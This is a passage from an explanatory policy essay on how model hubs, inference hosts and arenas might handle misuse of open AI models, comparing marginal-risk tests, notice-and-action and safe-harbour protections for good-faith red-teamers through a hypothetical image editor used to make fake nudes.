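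These numbers are invented, but the contrast is plausible. It is easy to lose control of files. Meta at first gave its LLaMA language model only to approved researchers, but people soon shared it over BitTorrent. Demo users may have neither the skill nor the equipment to do without the demo.

The hardware a host provides can matter more than the convenience it offers. An image model may run on a gaming computer, but the largest language models need several expensive processors. An inference host that runs an uncensored version of one may therefore add a great deal of risk, even though anyone can download the weights.

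Alan Woodward's complaint to Stokel-Walker about the scale at which hubs distribute uncensored models is also about marginal risk.

#### When every platform gives the same excuse

The test can excuse every hub. If ten hubs store the same abusive adapter, each can truthfully say that deleting its own copy would change very little, even though many people would never find the adapter if all ten deleted it. Each hub that keeps the adapter also strengthens the others' excuse. The test is therefore more useful to a regulator writing a rule for all hubs than to a single hub deciding whether to act.

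A test based on marginal risk also requires evidence that often doesn't exist. Kapoor and his co-authors found that research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks. Without that evidence, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. Most models stay up if critics must show that a hub adds harm, but many come down if the hub must show that it doesn't.

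### Protecting people who test in good faith

Outside testers find problems that companies miss, but testing a model's safeguards often looks like abusing it. Platforms' terms may forbid such tests, as Image Lab's do, and testers who break those terms could lose their accounts or be sued. Researchers conclude that companies should promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues propose that AI companies make two commitments to researchers who follow rules on disclosing what they find. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The legal commitment is not to sue these researchers, and the technical one is to protect their accounts from suspension. Independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies, so that a company couldn't simply exclude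 its critics.

An abuser can claim to be a researcher. Vetting and rules about method each deal with part of this problem. AI Forensics, for example, tested image editors with an AI-generated picture and showed Hugging Face the results before publishing them. A man who uses an image editor to undress a photograph of his neighbour and keeps the result has followed neither practice. Vetting can also exclude capable amateurs without a university affiliation.

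An arena open to everyone probably shouldn't qualify as a whole, because most of its visitors don't say why they are asking, follow a testing plan or report what they find. LMSYS's RedTeam Arena came closer to qualifying, because its players were openly trying to break models and its organisers planned to delay publication so that developers could respond. An arena could offer registered testers something similar alongside its ordinary battles.

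A safe harbour for researchers protects testers from companies. If an answer on an arena helped someone injure a neighbour, the arena would need a different kind of protection from the neighbour's claim, and the case for protecting researchers doesn't justify one.

### One image editor under all five approaches

In one hypothetical case, a popular open-weight image editor changes photographs according to typed instructions. Most people use it to repair old family pictures or remove strangers from holiday photos, but some use it to make fake nude images of women. A hub stores the weights and runs a free demo, an inference host sells access to the model, and an arena includes it in head-to-head comparisons where visitors can upload photographs.

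| Approach | Hub | Inference host | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest prevention | Test the demo, then require a filter or switch it off | Filter requests and pictures by default; cut off repeat abusers | Filter uploads and results |
| Action on notice | Fix or switch off the demo after a specific report; look for exact copies | Act against the customer or app that a report identifies | Remove reported pictures and fix the reported fault |
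| Neutral infrastructure | Obey the law and court orders | The same | The same |
| Marginal risk | Filter the demo; leave up a file that is widely available elsewhere | Filter, unless customers could easily get the same service elsewhere | Do little about a widely available editor, but more about an unreleased one |
| Good-faith testing | Let vetted testers probe the demo | Don't suspend vetted testers | Give vetted testers a separate track |

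Suppose a man uses the demo to make a fake nude of a colleague. If the hub had to test popular demos, it would probably have found the problem before he did. If it had to act only after being notified, his colleague would not be protected, although her report might protect the next woman. Under the neutral approach, the police would pursue the man if his country's law covers what he did and somebody can identify him. A safe harbour for testers would help only if one of them had examined the demo first and the hub had acted on the findings.

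The hub's strongest objection to a filter is that it would frustrate people repairing family photographs. This filter needn't frustrate many of them, because it only has to recognise nudity and sexualised pictures. It might still block parents restoring an old photograph of a baby in the bath, so the hub should let them appeal.

The stored file is harder to decide about. The editor has many good uses, and deleting one copy would do little if others remain. A log-in page wouldn't do much either. Gorwa and Veale warn that such gates can amount to "friction theatre" when the hub doesn't verify the contact details people enter. An adapter made specifically to undress people is easier to decide about, because deleting it would barely affect legitimate users of the editor.

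The marginal-risk approach is least stable when applied to the inference host. If a rival sells the same editor without a filter, the host can argue that its own filter only sends abusers to the rival, and the rival can make the same argument about the host. A rule requiring both to filter would remove this excuse and stop the more careful company from losing customers to the less careful one.

The arena can also make the editor more popular. If it ranks the editor first for following instructions, developers and app companies may choose the editor without learning that it also follows instructions to undress people. The arena could test this with pictures of consenting adults and publish the refusal rate beside the score. That would cost little and wouldn't require the arena to remove the editor or read anyone's private requests.
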